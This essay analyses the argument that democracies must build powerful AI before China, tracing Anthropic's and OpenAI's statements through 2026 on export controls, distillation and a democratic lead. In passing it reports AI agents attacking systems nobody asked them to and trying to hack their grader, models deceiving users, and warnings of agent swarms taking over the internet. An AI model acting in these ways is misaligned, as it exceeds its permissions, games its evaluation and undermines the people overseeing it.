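# The argument that democracies must build advanced AI before China does

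## The argument, its premises and its terms

Since 2024, several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence have argued that the United States and its allies must develop it before authoritarian states do, by which they nearly always mean China. US officials now make the same case, often more bluntly.

The same companies also warn that AI may escape human control. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills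 everyone within a decade above 10%, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is in a similar position. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved the safety problem well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called since 2024 for a US-led coalition to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI (Fortune, 2024).

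These views do not obviously contradict each other. Someone who expects others to build a dangerous machine whatever he does may reasonably want to build it himself, provided he can handle it. Whether the AI developers are in that position depends on several claims, some of which are hard to reconcile with the warnings.

### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that train them. Powerful AI is what those companies expect to reach soon, or may have nearly reached: AI that matches or beats top human experts in most intellectual fields and can act on its own for long periods. Amodei calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an early-2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described models that could do anything a remote worker does at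 a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that they would arrive in two to four years. Other people use terms with overlapping meanings, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It arises because developers adjust a modern model until it scores well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then hope that what it has learned carries over to new situations. Pachocki distinguishes two possible failures. The model may not pursue the goal someone sets it, or it may lack the broader principles that would keep it reasonable when instructions are unclear or conflict.

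The standard example in 2026 is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. They respected one limit, which was not to trick people into helping, but did not respect others that they should have inferred from the spirit of their training.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. A misaligned system that is too weak to resist correction does only minor harm. Amodei worried that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage.

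AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, a process that developers call recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's own count, its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work. This process supports the case for hurrying because it could turn a small lead into a large one, and the case against because it could outpace people's ability to understand the systems. Amodei's answer is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

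Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, treats compute as the most important ingredient in AI development. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

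Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei argued at CFR that they still matter as AI gets cheaper to build. Many people thought otherwise in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model at low cost. Amodei's reason was that cheaper methods help developers with any budget. If $10 million now buys what once cost $1 billion, then $1 billion now buys something much better, and the side with more chips is still ahead.

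Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training examples, which can copy part of the stronger model's ability for a small share of its cost. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale to American models, including its own, so it is an interested party. If the accusation is right, Chinese laboratories gain part of every American advance, and the lead (the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's) is harder to widen than one would expect from spending alone.

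### Four premises and a conclusion

The China argument, stripped of rhetoric, runs as follows.

1. Somebody will build powerful AI soon, even if democracies hold back.
2. Whoever leads gains decisive power.
3. An authoritarian lead would be much worse than a democratic one.
4. The leader can keep control of what it builds.

Therefore developers in democracies should build powerful AI, because an authoritarian state, above all China, would otherwise lead.

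Few people state all four premises together. Amodei comes close in one sentence of his November essay, which says that authoritarian states must be kept from building AI first and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it isn't. His argument therefore depends on premise 4, and the warnings about loss of control are evidence against that premise.

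Risks that exist whoever builds advanced AI do not automatically defeat the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who builds powerful AI has a one-in-five chance of losing control of it, and that China will build it regardless. The world then faces that risk whether or not democracies take part. If a democratic project would replace the Chinese one, the risk is the same either way, and the choice between them depends on premise 3. A developer can therefore fear its own product and still want to build it first.

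The arithmetic fails, however, if competition itself raises the odds, for example because both sides skip tests to save time, or if China would have slowed down had the United States done so. A democratic project also may not replace the Chinese one. If China finishes its own system a year later, the world runs the risk twice, and two independent one-in-five chances combine to 36%. The total would be lower if the leader had used its year to make the second attempt safer or to defend against it. Anthropic accepts that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and concludes that the lead should be wider.

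Stefan Bauschard, a commentator who accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, raises a different difficulty in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became strong enough to overwhelm every other source of national power. A stronger version of premise 2 therefore makes premise 4 harder to prove.

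### What "must build it first" can mean

People who accept the conclusion can still disagree about what to do on Monday morning, because it has at least three readings.

The argument's most modest claim is that democracies should keep building advanced AI rather than stop on their own while others continue. It does not address how fast they should build, and Bauschard concedes it.

On a much stronger reading, democracies must build advanced AI as fast as possible. This reading also assumes that a rival can use any time spent on caution to get ahead, and that falling behind would be worse than whatever the caution might have prevented. Pachocki rejects this reading. He thinks defenders need better models, but that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes.

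An intermediate reading is that democracies need only stay ahead by a sufficient margin. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of China's best and that tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both measures work by slowing the follower, so on this reading a country can improve its position without speeding up. A developer that is twelve months ahead could also spend three months on safety work and still be nine months ahead, as long as its rival did not speed up. This reading lets Amodei ask for both slower progress and a preserved American lead in the same essay.

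Saying that a lead "suffices" requires specifying how large it must be and why. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, by how much and for how long. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the company expects a continuing contest. But without a finish line, it is harder to say when a lead has served its purpose, and the goal can shift from a sufficient lead to the largest possible one.

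Much of the public language is ambiguous between these readings. According to Semafor's summary, Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies but carefully to avoid catastrophe. Readers can take that as a demand for speed or for restraint, and the China argument alone does not establish which should take priority.

### Two other reasons for building

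Some of developers' reasons for building AI, such as its benefits, don't depend on China. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, delaying AI would mean more deaths. That is a reason to develop the technology soon, but patients have no obvious stake in which country develops it first.

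The other reason is influence over competitors. Amodei argues that a careful company can make caution a competitive advantage. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says in his November essay that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. His older example, which he gave at CFR, is the responsible scaling policy, a set of safety and security requirements that tighten as models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and other companies followed within months.

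That evidence is Amodei's own account, and it concerns companies that compete for the same staff and customers. Showing that the same pressures apply to a Chinese laboratory would require a separate argument. The influence argument also has a drawback, which Amodei admits. A company influences others more when it leads, but by leading it also speeds up the whole field.

The strongest reason Pachocki sees for training much smarter models quickly is defence against dangerous AI, whoever made it, and his essay makes that case without mentioning China. Developers often combine such reasons with the China argument. A reader testing that argument has to separate them, because a good case for curing cancer or repairing insecure software does not help establish premise 2 or premise 3.

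### Before 2024

The idea of a national contest for AI is older than the companies' version of it. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to keep pace with the world's leaders in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of the plan is industrial policy, with a target of a trillion yuan for the core AI industry. American writers have cited the 2030 target ever since as proof of intent, though aiming to be the primary centre of innovation falls short of planning to dominate other countries.

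That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge, but people who quote him usually leave this out. Altman used both Putin's remark and China's target in his 2024 op-ed.

In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the idea institutional backing. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, an early form of the sufficient margin. In October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on sales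 of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The commission wrote before ChatGPT existed and worried mainly about economic and military strength. From 2024, the developers also claimed that AI might soon rival human experts at nearly everything, and warned that it might not stay under control.

### The official version in 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has made the plainest official statement of the argument. In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, he said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, noted that he ranked this risk above both safety and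 job losses.

By September Bessent was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. His reason, according to the wire report in CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*, was that American military spending would no longer be enough to protect the country if China took the lead. This is a strong form of premise 2, but Bessent offered it as a warning and did not explain how better models would offset American military power.

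Bessent's position allows for talks with China. He has argued since May that China discusses AI safety only because the United States is ahead. On this view, the lead provides bargaining power as well as protection. On 10 November, shortly before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent described a new dialogue between the two governments on superintelligence, the administration's preferred word. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists shared testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents among the dialogue's aims.

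Bessent, giving the official version of the argument, also acknowledged the problem behind premise 4 when he spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. But according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), when Trump and Xi agreed on the alert channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

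## Entente: Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Bessent gives little explanation for his warnings about a Chinese lead. Anthropic has tried to supply one since October 2024, mostly in essays that Amodei publishes under his own name. Its policy advice has hardly changed: keep advanced chips from China, keep the best models in the hands of democracies, and draw other countries in. Its reasons have changed more. At first the lead was meant to protect democracies from dictators, but by 2026 Amodei also wanted it to allow time to make AI safe.

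### The plan of October 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about what could go right with AI, such as faster medical research and less poverty. He did not expect peace and democracy to benefit in the same way, because political conflict, unlike disease, has people on both sides and AI can help both. If anything, he worried that autocrats would gain more, because AI seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance.

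Amodei proposed an entente strategy as his "current guess" at a remedy. *Entente* is French for an understanding, and historians use it for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei said that a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, laid out roughly the same plan, and he took the name from its title. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and reports that others privately call it "crush China".

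In the plan, a coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives it a clear, perhaps temporary, advantage in powerful AI. The coalition then uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of AI for any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they too would do better to stop competing, take the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

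Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991". After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, many people in the West believed for some years that liberal democracy had won for good, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested. Amodei thinks history has refuted that belief, but that democracies with superior AI might make it true.

He also hoped to change autocracies from within. Democracies could use their better AI to provide information that dictators can't block. Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on a population, and Amodei imagined an AI with superhuman skill at this in everyone's pocket. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary from January 2025, described this part as new. Washington was already restricting chips, but the commentator had not seen a published plan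 to offer autocracies benefits for leaving the competition and then use the same technology to defeat their censorship.

Amodei offers the Chinese Communist Party a share of AI's benefits if it gives up competing, but he also hopes that AI will help China's citizens remove it. A Party leader who read the essay would have little reason to expect that accepting the offer would keep him in power. The offer may well attract a poor country that wants better medicine, but with China the coalition would have to rely mostly on military superiority.

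Amodei spent little time defending the premises. He discussed international politics assuming that everything else had gone well, so he took for granted that the technology would be under control (premise 4). For premise 3, he mostly relied on readers to agree that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate".

### A world with one AI power or two

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that made many people doubt export controls, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defends the controls and gives the most specific early argument for premise 2.

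Amodei argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by perhaps a factor of four each year, so somebody was bound to produce a much cheaper model around that time. DeepSeek's underlying model roughly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older. The company reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Export controls could therefore work despite some smuggling, he argued, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still.

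If China got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries. Amodei did not think the two countries would stay equal. China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and it has a larger industrial base to build what its AI designs, so it might take a commanding lead in everything. If China did not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI. AI can help make better AI, so a temporary lead might become durable.

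The argument requires democracies to have a lead, since a tie would favour China. It also partly answers Bauschard, who asks why models are treated as decisive while manufacturing, energy and logistics get less attention. In this essay manufacturing is the reason that parity is not enough. But Amodei then has to show that a lead in models outweighs a disadvantage in factories, and he supports this mainly with the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. He had expected less from that process in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote in a footnote that its effect would probably be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence eventually limit progress. He did not claim certainty in either essay, but his argument in the later one depends on the effect being large. When ChinaTalk interviewed him about the later essay, he gave a simpler reason, that having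 very many smart entities able to control anything virtual would be a source of power in many ways.

This is in some tension with premise 1. Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that can keep China from getting millions of chips. If they can do that, a democracy could slow down while the controls hold without handing powerful AI to China, so more effective controls weaken the case for hurrying.

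In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep China from military dominance and that everyone should enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine. The same chips can run both drug research and weapons research, so China would have to receive the benefits in some other form, such as finished medicines or access to American models. Anthropic has since closed off most of that access for its own models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company at a US Senate hearing that December, said that since September it had refused service to companies anywhere with majority owners in China or other restricted regions, as well as to users in those regions.

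### The Paris statement

In February 2025 Anthropic issued a short statement calling the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris, a missed opportunity. Anthropic demanded first that democracies lead in AI and that authoritarian countries not use it to establish global military dominance. Second, it demanded that governments take the security risks of AI more seriously, including misuse by terrorists and loss of control. It added that its research had shown models deceiving users and pursuing unintended goals when developers do not train them very carefully. Its third demand concerned jobs and the economy.

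Here the company put the China argument next to the main reason to doubt premise 4, but did not say what to do when they conflict. It asked everyone to "move faster" on all of it. That is easy to accept for passing laws or funding research, but it is less clear whether a company that has just described deceptive models should also build models faster.

### January 2026: autocracy and the buffer

Amodei addressed that conflict in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one taken by anyone else. The adviser would want to know what the country intends and who controls it.

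Amodei argues for premise 3 mostly in his discussion of who would control powerful AI. Today's dictators need soldiers, police and informers, some of whom will refuse to carry out the worst orders. Powerful AI removes this limit. Amodei describes swarms of autonomous drones that could follow every citizen, surveillance that could read all electronic communication and find disloyalty before it spreads, propaganda from an AI companion that its target has used for years, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He thinks that if only one country had such AI, the rest of the world would be like mice fighting humans.

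He took three objections seriously.

* Nuclear weapons might deter an attacker. Amodei answers that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, or that a country might be taken over by surveillance and propaganda, with no obvious moment at which to retaliate.
* Defences such as counter-drones might keep pace. He thinks they will, but only for countries whose AI is about as good as the attacker's, which brings back the problem of a lead that feeds on itself.
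* Several AI powers might balance one another. Even then, he writes, each could crush its own population and become very hard to overthrow.

The last answer makes premise 3 less dependent on premise 2. An AI-equipped autocracy would be terrible for the people living in it even if it never gained decisive power over anyone else. An American lead would not obviously help them, though. A lead stops China from dominating other countries, but preventing repression inside China would require keeping sufficiently strong AI out of the Party's hands permanently.

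Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, democracies with strong AI second, and AI companies fourth, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to say this about the companies. Operating these tools takes so few people that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its army and spies from turning on its citizens. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. A critic in Current Affairs called his view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", a story of good democracies stopping bad autocracies. The critic also objected that Amodei is strengthening an American military whose current commander the critic considers an unhinged imperialist. Amodei does consider the danger from democracies,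 but his safeguards are mostly laws and norms that the government he wants to arm would have to accept.

He then wrote that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead, a conflict the Paris statement had not addressed. He considered it untenable to stop, or even to slow down substantially, because the recipe for powerful AI is simple enough that if one company does not use it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement.

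Amodei's solution was for the United States to withhold chips from China, since nobody can take away China's knowledge of how to build advanced AI. That would slow the autocracies for a few years and give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. In a footnote he says he doesn't think a longer delay is possible, because China will eventually make its own chips. Democracies would therefore lose the buffer even if they didn't use it, and a company that used those years only to go faster would gain nothing in safety. Amodei wanted industry standards and regulation to prevent this. At that point he expected only "a slight moderation" of progress, much less than he asked for in September.

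He repeated the point about chips at Davos that month, while Donald Trump was easing the ban on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

### May 2026: two scenarios for 2028

The policy paper *2028*, which Anthropic wrote for American policymakers, is the most complete statement of the company's position on China, as distinct from the views Amodei gives in his essays. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* conveys its tone well enough.

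The urgency came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. It can find flaws in software and chain them together into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The company expected AI to improve faster, partly because models were increasingly being used to help build their successors. It thought that people might look back on 2026 as the year the United States had the chance to pull away from China.

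Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and plenty of energy and data but lack compute, and that they have stayed close by getting around American restrictions in two ways. The first is obtaining access to American chips. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asian data centres, using chips they could not legally import. The controls do not cover this use of overseas data centres because they restrict selling a chip, not using it from abroad. The second way is distillation, which Anthropic says involves thousands of fraudulent accounts.

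From there the paper goes in two directions.

In Anthropic's preferred scenario, policymakers close both routes. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a model as far beyond its predecessors as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules. American AI runs most of the world economy, Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies, and the lead attracts talent and allies, which extend it further. Anthropic also expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing, including on AI governance.

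In the other scenario, policymakers do nothing or loosen the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China's government and companies adopt them faster. China's cyber forces get into critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres with second-rate but adequate models, especially in poorer countries, and the Party gains influence wherever they operate.

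Anthropic introduces this second scenario as one in which Chinese companies catch up with America and even overtake it, but in the detailed version they are still a few months behind in 2028. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", so the bad outcome roughly continues the present gap in model quality. It is bad because China uses its AI more effectively and sells it more widely.

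The paper divides the competition into four fronts: who develops the most capable models ("intelligence"), who puts AI to use across the economy and government (domestic adoption), whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on (global distribution), and who remains politically stable while the economy changes (resilience). Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, but it also says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. That is sensible, and much weaker than the claim that whoever has the best model gains decisive power. If adoption can cancel out a lead of several months, someone needs to show that it could not cancel out a lead of twelve. Anthropic says the lead matters mainly because a government can field a new military capability in weeks, so a year's head start in models would be close to a year's head start in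 weapons that depend on them.

The company asks for three policies.

1. Close the loopholes in export controls, which means acting against smuggling, foreign data centres and gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement.
2. Defend American models against distillation. Congress could make clear that the practice is illegal, and companies could share information about attacks with each other and with the government.
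3. Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on American chips and models before they commit to Chinese ones.

The first two requests address the intelligence front, and the third addresses distribution. No request is specifically about domestic adoption, although China's advantage there causes much of the harm in the bad scenario. Anthropic explicitly leaves resilience for another time.

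Anthropic objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line, but this seems to conflict with other passages of the paper. The company hopes to "lock in" the lead, speaks of a potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity and ends by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028". One way to reconcile these statements is that early leads compound. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and better models then help to build the next ones. In that case 2028 matters more than 2038 even though the contest continues. But if leads compound, at some point the follower can no longer catch up, which is effectively a finish line.

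The two scenarios also leave a lot out. They differ in whether Washington adopts Anthropic's policies, and all the benefits follow if it does. Anthropic includes no scenario in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up with its own chips, or in which American companies get their 24-month lead and then lose control of what they have built. Anthropic worries about the safety of Chinese models and the pressure of a close race, but the paper never mentions loss of control. Four months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had made that possibility the first and longest part of his discussion of risks.

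### June 2026: terms of membership

*Policy on the AI Exponential* returned to the coalition, though Amodei no longer used the word entente, and proposed terms for its members. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would make their safety rules compatible, so that a company could satisfy several regulators with the same tests, and coordinate medical approvals so that new drugs reached people sooner. They would also defend one another with AI, help each other through unemployment crises, and renounce AI-powered repression at home.

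The terms are gentler than in 2024, when a country earned the benefits by supporting a strategy to promote democracy. Each member now keeps full authority over its own affairs, and states that are "less naturally aligned" can join if they meet the coalition's standards. Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join eventually, but he would still make staying outside the coalition less and less attractive. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read the essay as a plan for reshaping the international order as well as for managing technical risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* drew a similar conclusion.

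To support premise 2, Amodei suggested that a nation facing another whose AI is three years ahead could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. In a country of 100 million AI geniuses, he explained, 10 million could work on strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. But a month earlier, Anthropic had hoped for a lead of one to two years, and the existing lead was several months. How decisive those shorter leads would be depends on how fast AI is improving at the time, which the comparison doesn't address.

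He also wanted governments to do more about premise 4 than any earlier text had proposed. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. The coalition would coordinate these rules among its members. The plan makes the lead and the safety work parts of one programme, at least on paper.

Much of that programme depends on the US government, whose actions that month were inconsistent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. That looks like an early version of the stick. Shortly afterwards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals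 from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order also covered citizens of allied democracies, which makes it harder for a coalition to attract members by sharing AI.

### What each text argues and what it assumes

| Text | Premise 1: someone will build it soon | Premise 2: the leader gains decisive power | Premise 3: an authoritarian lead is much worse | Premise 4: the leader can keep control |
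|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Assumes | Assumes | Asserts briefly | Assumes |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Argues for 2026–2027, but thinks controls could keep China out | Argues | Mostly assumes | Assumes |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Assumes, with 2030 as the likely limit | Assumes | Assumes | Raises doubts |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Argues | Argues | Argues at length | Argues, and admits serious doubts |
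| Anthropic, May 2026 | Argues that China is close behind | Argues, but gives adoption a large role | Argues | Assumes |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Assumes | Argues by comparison | Refers back to January | Proposes laws to secure it |

Only the January 2026 essay argues for all four premises. Its case for premise 4 rests on better training, methods for looking inside models, monitoring and legislation, and Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk but not inevitable. A policymaker who read only the May paper would see the argument for a lead but not its most doubtful premise.

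### The race to the top

Anthropic also uses the word "race" in a different sense. Its "race to the top" is meant to counter a race to the bottom, in which companies cut back on safety because their competitors do. Amodei expects it to work in several ways besides through recruits who tell other companies why they turned them down. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that anyone can copy. Customers and journalists sometimes reward a responsible practice, which gives other companies a reason to adopt it. Detailed public reports on risks help outsiders judge the whole industry. Amodei thinks even a company that is not in the lead can exert some of this influence.

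Amodei's January 2026 essay illustrates the limits of the race to the top. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. Some other companies have built similar filters, which is how the race to the top is meant to work. But Amodei worries that any company could save money by dropping them, and that the rest would then feel pressure to follow. He concludes that voluntary action by one company cannot solve the problem, so he wants laws as well.

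In November Amodei denied that the phrase means beating less careful developers to powerful AI, though his earlier texts could reasonably be read that way. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly, and in January 2025 he wrote that companies in democracies must have better models than China's if they want to prevail. In the November essay itself, he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

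These positions are compatible if they concern different rivals. Anthropic hopes to influence OpenAI or Google by example, and wants to hold China back by denying it chips. Its example would have less effect on Chinese laboratories, which can copy a published safety technique but have few recruits or customers who could choose Anthropic instead. Amodei can therefore reject rushing to stay ahead of China only as long as export controls keep the lead wide enough. If the controls fail, democracies must again choose between speeding up and letting China draw level.

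## "Democratic AI": OpenAI's case and the meanings of the word

OpenAI made the China argument publicly three months before Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. It calls its goal "democratic AI". Its case relies less than Anthropic's on keeping chips from China, and more on getting American AI to as many people as possible. But OpenAI uses "democratic" to mean several things, and its argument is much stronger for some of these meanings than for others.

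### Two futures

In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, Altman asked who would control the future of AI and offered two possibilities, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*. Either the United States and its allies would develop AI, spread its benefits and open access to it, or governments and movements that do not share their values would use AI to strengthen and extend their own power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He thought the United States was ahead but could easily lose its lead, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it.

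Axios (2024), which interviewed Altman before the op-ed appeared, quoted his description of what authoritarian rulers would do if they led in AI. They would keep its benefits in science, health and education to themselves to stay in power. They would also force American and other companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. The threat to American companies presupposes premise 2, since a foreign government could hardly compel them unless its lead gave it great power abroad.

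Altman asked for four things.

1. Security: better defences for data centres, so that hackers cannot steal training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough compute run it.
2. Infrastructure: many more data centres and power plants. He compared them to the early fibre-optic cables that, in his view, kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
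3. Commercial diplomacy: clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and on which chips, training data and code companies may place in data centres abroad.
4. Global norms: new international institutions. His models were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and ICANN, the body that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate internet addresses.

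Security and infrastructure protect the lead, and commercial diplomacy determines who may share in it. Only the proposal for global norms could restrain the leader. It has two very different models, the IAEA, which sends inspectors, and ICANN, which keeps web addresses working. ICANN would be a poor model for a body that has to stop a dangerous project.

None of the four measures deals with loss of control. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group for AI safety laws, replied in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that cybersecurity and export controls were needed but not enough.

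The claim that there is no third option also conflates who leads with how widely the benefits spread. By 2026, an American company had kept its best model to itself and a Chinese company had given one away. A future in which people lose control of AI fits neither option either, and Altman had warned of it for years. In a February 2015 blog post, quoted in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

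### From op-ed to programme

Three months after the op-ed, the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) published its position the same day. It wrote that democracies should continue to lead in AI, guided by "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". It named democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability as the four values for its national security work. Under democratic values, it wrote that AI should promote freedom and protect individual rights, and that this would require steps to "democratize access". So within two sentences, "democratic" referred first to rights and then to the number of users. Under safety, OpenAI promised to protect people from harm and to evaluate each proposed use. Those commitments concern what customers do with AI, and the statement does not address AI that acts against its users' wishes.

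Google adopted nearly the same sentence in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, a post announcing new AI principles, the company wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. The old principles dated from 2018, when Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. Those principles ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Quartz reported that the new version dropped both pledges. A company can reasonably want to help a democracy defend itself, which would explain dropping the pledge on weapons, but it is harder to see why respect for human rights required dropping the one on surveillance.

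Google did mention loss of control in one line of the same post, writing that its updated safety framework would address the risk of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". The line is in a different part of the post from the passage on democracies, and Google did not connect the two.

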